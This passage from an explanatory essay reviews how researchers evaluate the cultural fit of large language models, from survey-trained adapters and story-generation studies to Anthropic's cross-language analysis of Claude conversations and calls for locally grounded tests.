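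This makes the paper's main recommendation hard to assess. Adding the NORMAD etiquette stories to the survey data raised distinctiveness from 0.76 to 0.89 for Llama, from 0.81 to 0.83 for Gemma 2 and from 0.92 to 0.94 for Qwen 2.5. The adapters may have become either more specialised or more alike. With Wikipedia articles added as well as the stories, none of the three models had higher distinctiveness than with the survey data alone. On the offensiveness task itself, the stories raised Llama's F1 by 11 points but changed the other two models' F1 by less than one point.

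Survey training thus gave no dependable improvement on this task. This doesn't necessarily mean that survey fit is a poor guide to performance on it, because the training may have failed to bring the models' values closer to those in the survey. The researchers didn't report how closely each adapted model matched the survey.

An earlier study of stories left a similar gap. In *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, Bhatt and Diaz (2024) asked six models, all now old, to write children's stories and explain topics for people of 193 nationalities. A typical task was to write a story about honesty for a Japanese child. The texts differed more between nationalities than between repeated attempts for the same nationality, and they contained local details. For example, GPT-3.5's stories for Indian children had characters called Raj and Priya, along with temples and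 peacocks.

Bhatt and Diaz then checked whether models wrote similar texts for countries with similar values. For each country, they ranked the other countries by how many words and phrases their texts shared with that country's, and again by how close their survey values were to its own. The two rankings were only weakly related. For most models, the relationship was slightly positive when the values came from Hofstede's scores and slightly negative when they came from the World Values Survey. Bhatt and Diaz concluded that a model could reflect every country's values perfectly in a survey and still lack cultural competence in practical tasks.

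Shared words are weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be right. Two countries can have similar values but very different names, foods and animals, so stories that suited each perfectly would still share few words. Bhatt and Diaz also compared the texts with people's survey answers, not the models' own, so they didn't test whether models that do better on surveys write more suitable stories. Nobody from the countries rated the stories, and they call for such ratings.

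### From tests to use

A company that runs a chatbot can study how the chatbot behaves in real conversations, as Anthropic did in *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. According to The Decoder, Anthropic analysed 309,815 anonymised conversations from two weeks in May. They covered three versions of Claude and the 20 most common languages on its website, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) explains that Anthropic kept only tasks with no single right answer, such as deciding whether to take a new job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then identified which of 339 values each conversation expressed, and a statistical method condensed these into four scales.

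Claude's replies varied most across languages on a scale from warmth to rigour. Business Today's *Anthropic study puts Hindi among Claude's warmest languages* (2026) reports that replies in Hindi and Arabic leaned towards emotional warmth and care, while those in English and Russian leaned towards precision and analysis.

Sampling error is a minor problem here. With 5,000 conversations, a share of 50% has a margin of error of only 1.4 percentage points. Comparability is a bigger problem, because people who write in Hindi may want different things from those who write in English. Anthropic controlled statistically for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, but no such list of controls can be complete. The four scales also captured only about 15% of the remaining variation between conversations. A Claude model did the labelling, and if it labelled ordinary Arabic courtesy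 as warmth, some of the difference comes from the labels. Anthropic tested for this but couldn't fully rule it out.

The results also don't show whether Hindi speakers want a warmer reply. A model's replies can vary between languages without reflecting differences between the speakers. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one model's moral judgements in several languages with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The judgements varied by language, but the variation did not preserve the moral differences between countries. Someone would have to ask the people who receive Claude's replies whether the warmth suits them.

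In *Culture is Everywhere*, Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should start from local people and what they use models for. The paper contains no experiments, but its examples are persuasive. In Korea, an email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather. A test of email writing based on English would not check for this remark and might even penalize it as padding. One Korean user was a little offended when ChatGPT switched to informal speech, which changed the relationship from assistant to friend. Neither case would show up in a survey of values or a quiz about Korean customs. Oh and colleagues want local people to help choose the tasks and decide what counts as a good answer.

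This is harder than running a questionnaire. Public collections of conversations come largely from Western users. In WildChat, for example, 53.7% of the requests are in English and over 40% of the internet addresses are in Western countries. Such collections also leave out people who tried a chatbot, found it unsuitable and stopped using it, and their views matter most for a test of cultural fit. Paying local people to judge long replies is expensive, and using a model as the judge brings back the problem of whose standards it applies.

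Researchers who test models on realistic tasks still have to extrapolate. Oh and colleagues cite a study in which simple tests of gender bias didn't predict bias in two practical tasks, writing bedtime stories and preparing English lessons. Results on one practical task didn't predict results on the other either. If the same is true of cultural fit, a model that writes excellent emails in Korean may still give a Korean family poor advice about caring for a grandparent, and researchers would have to test that separately.
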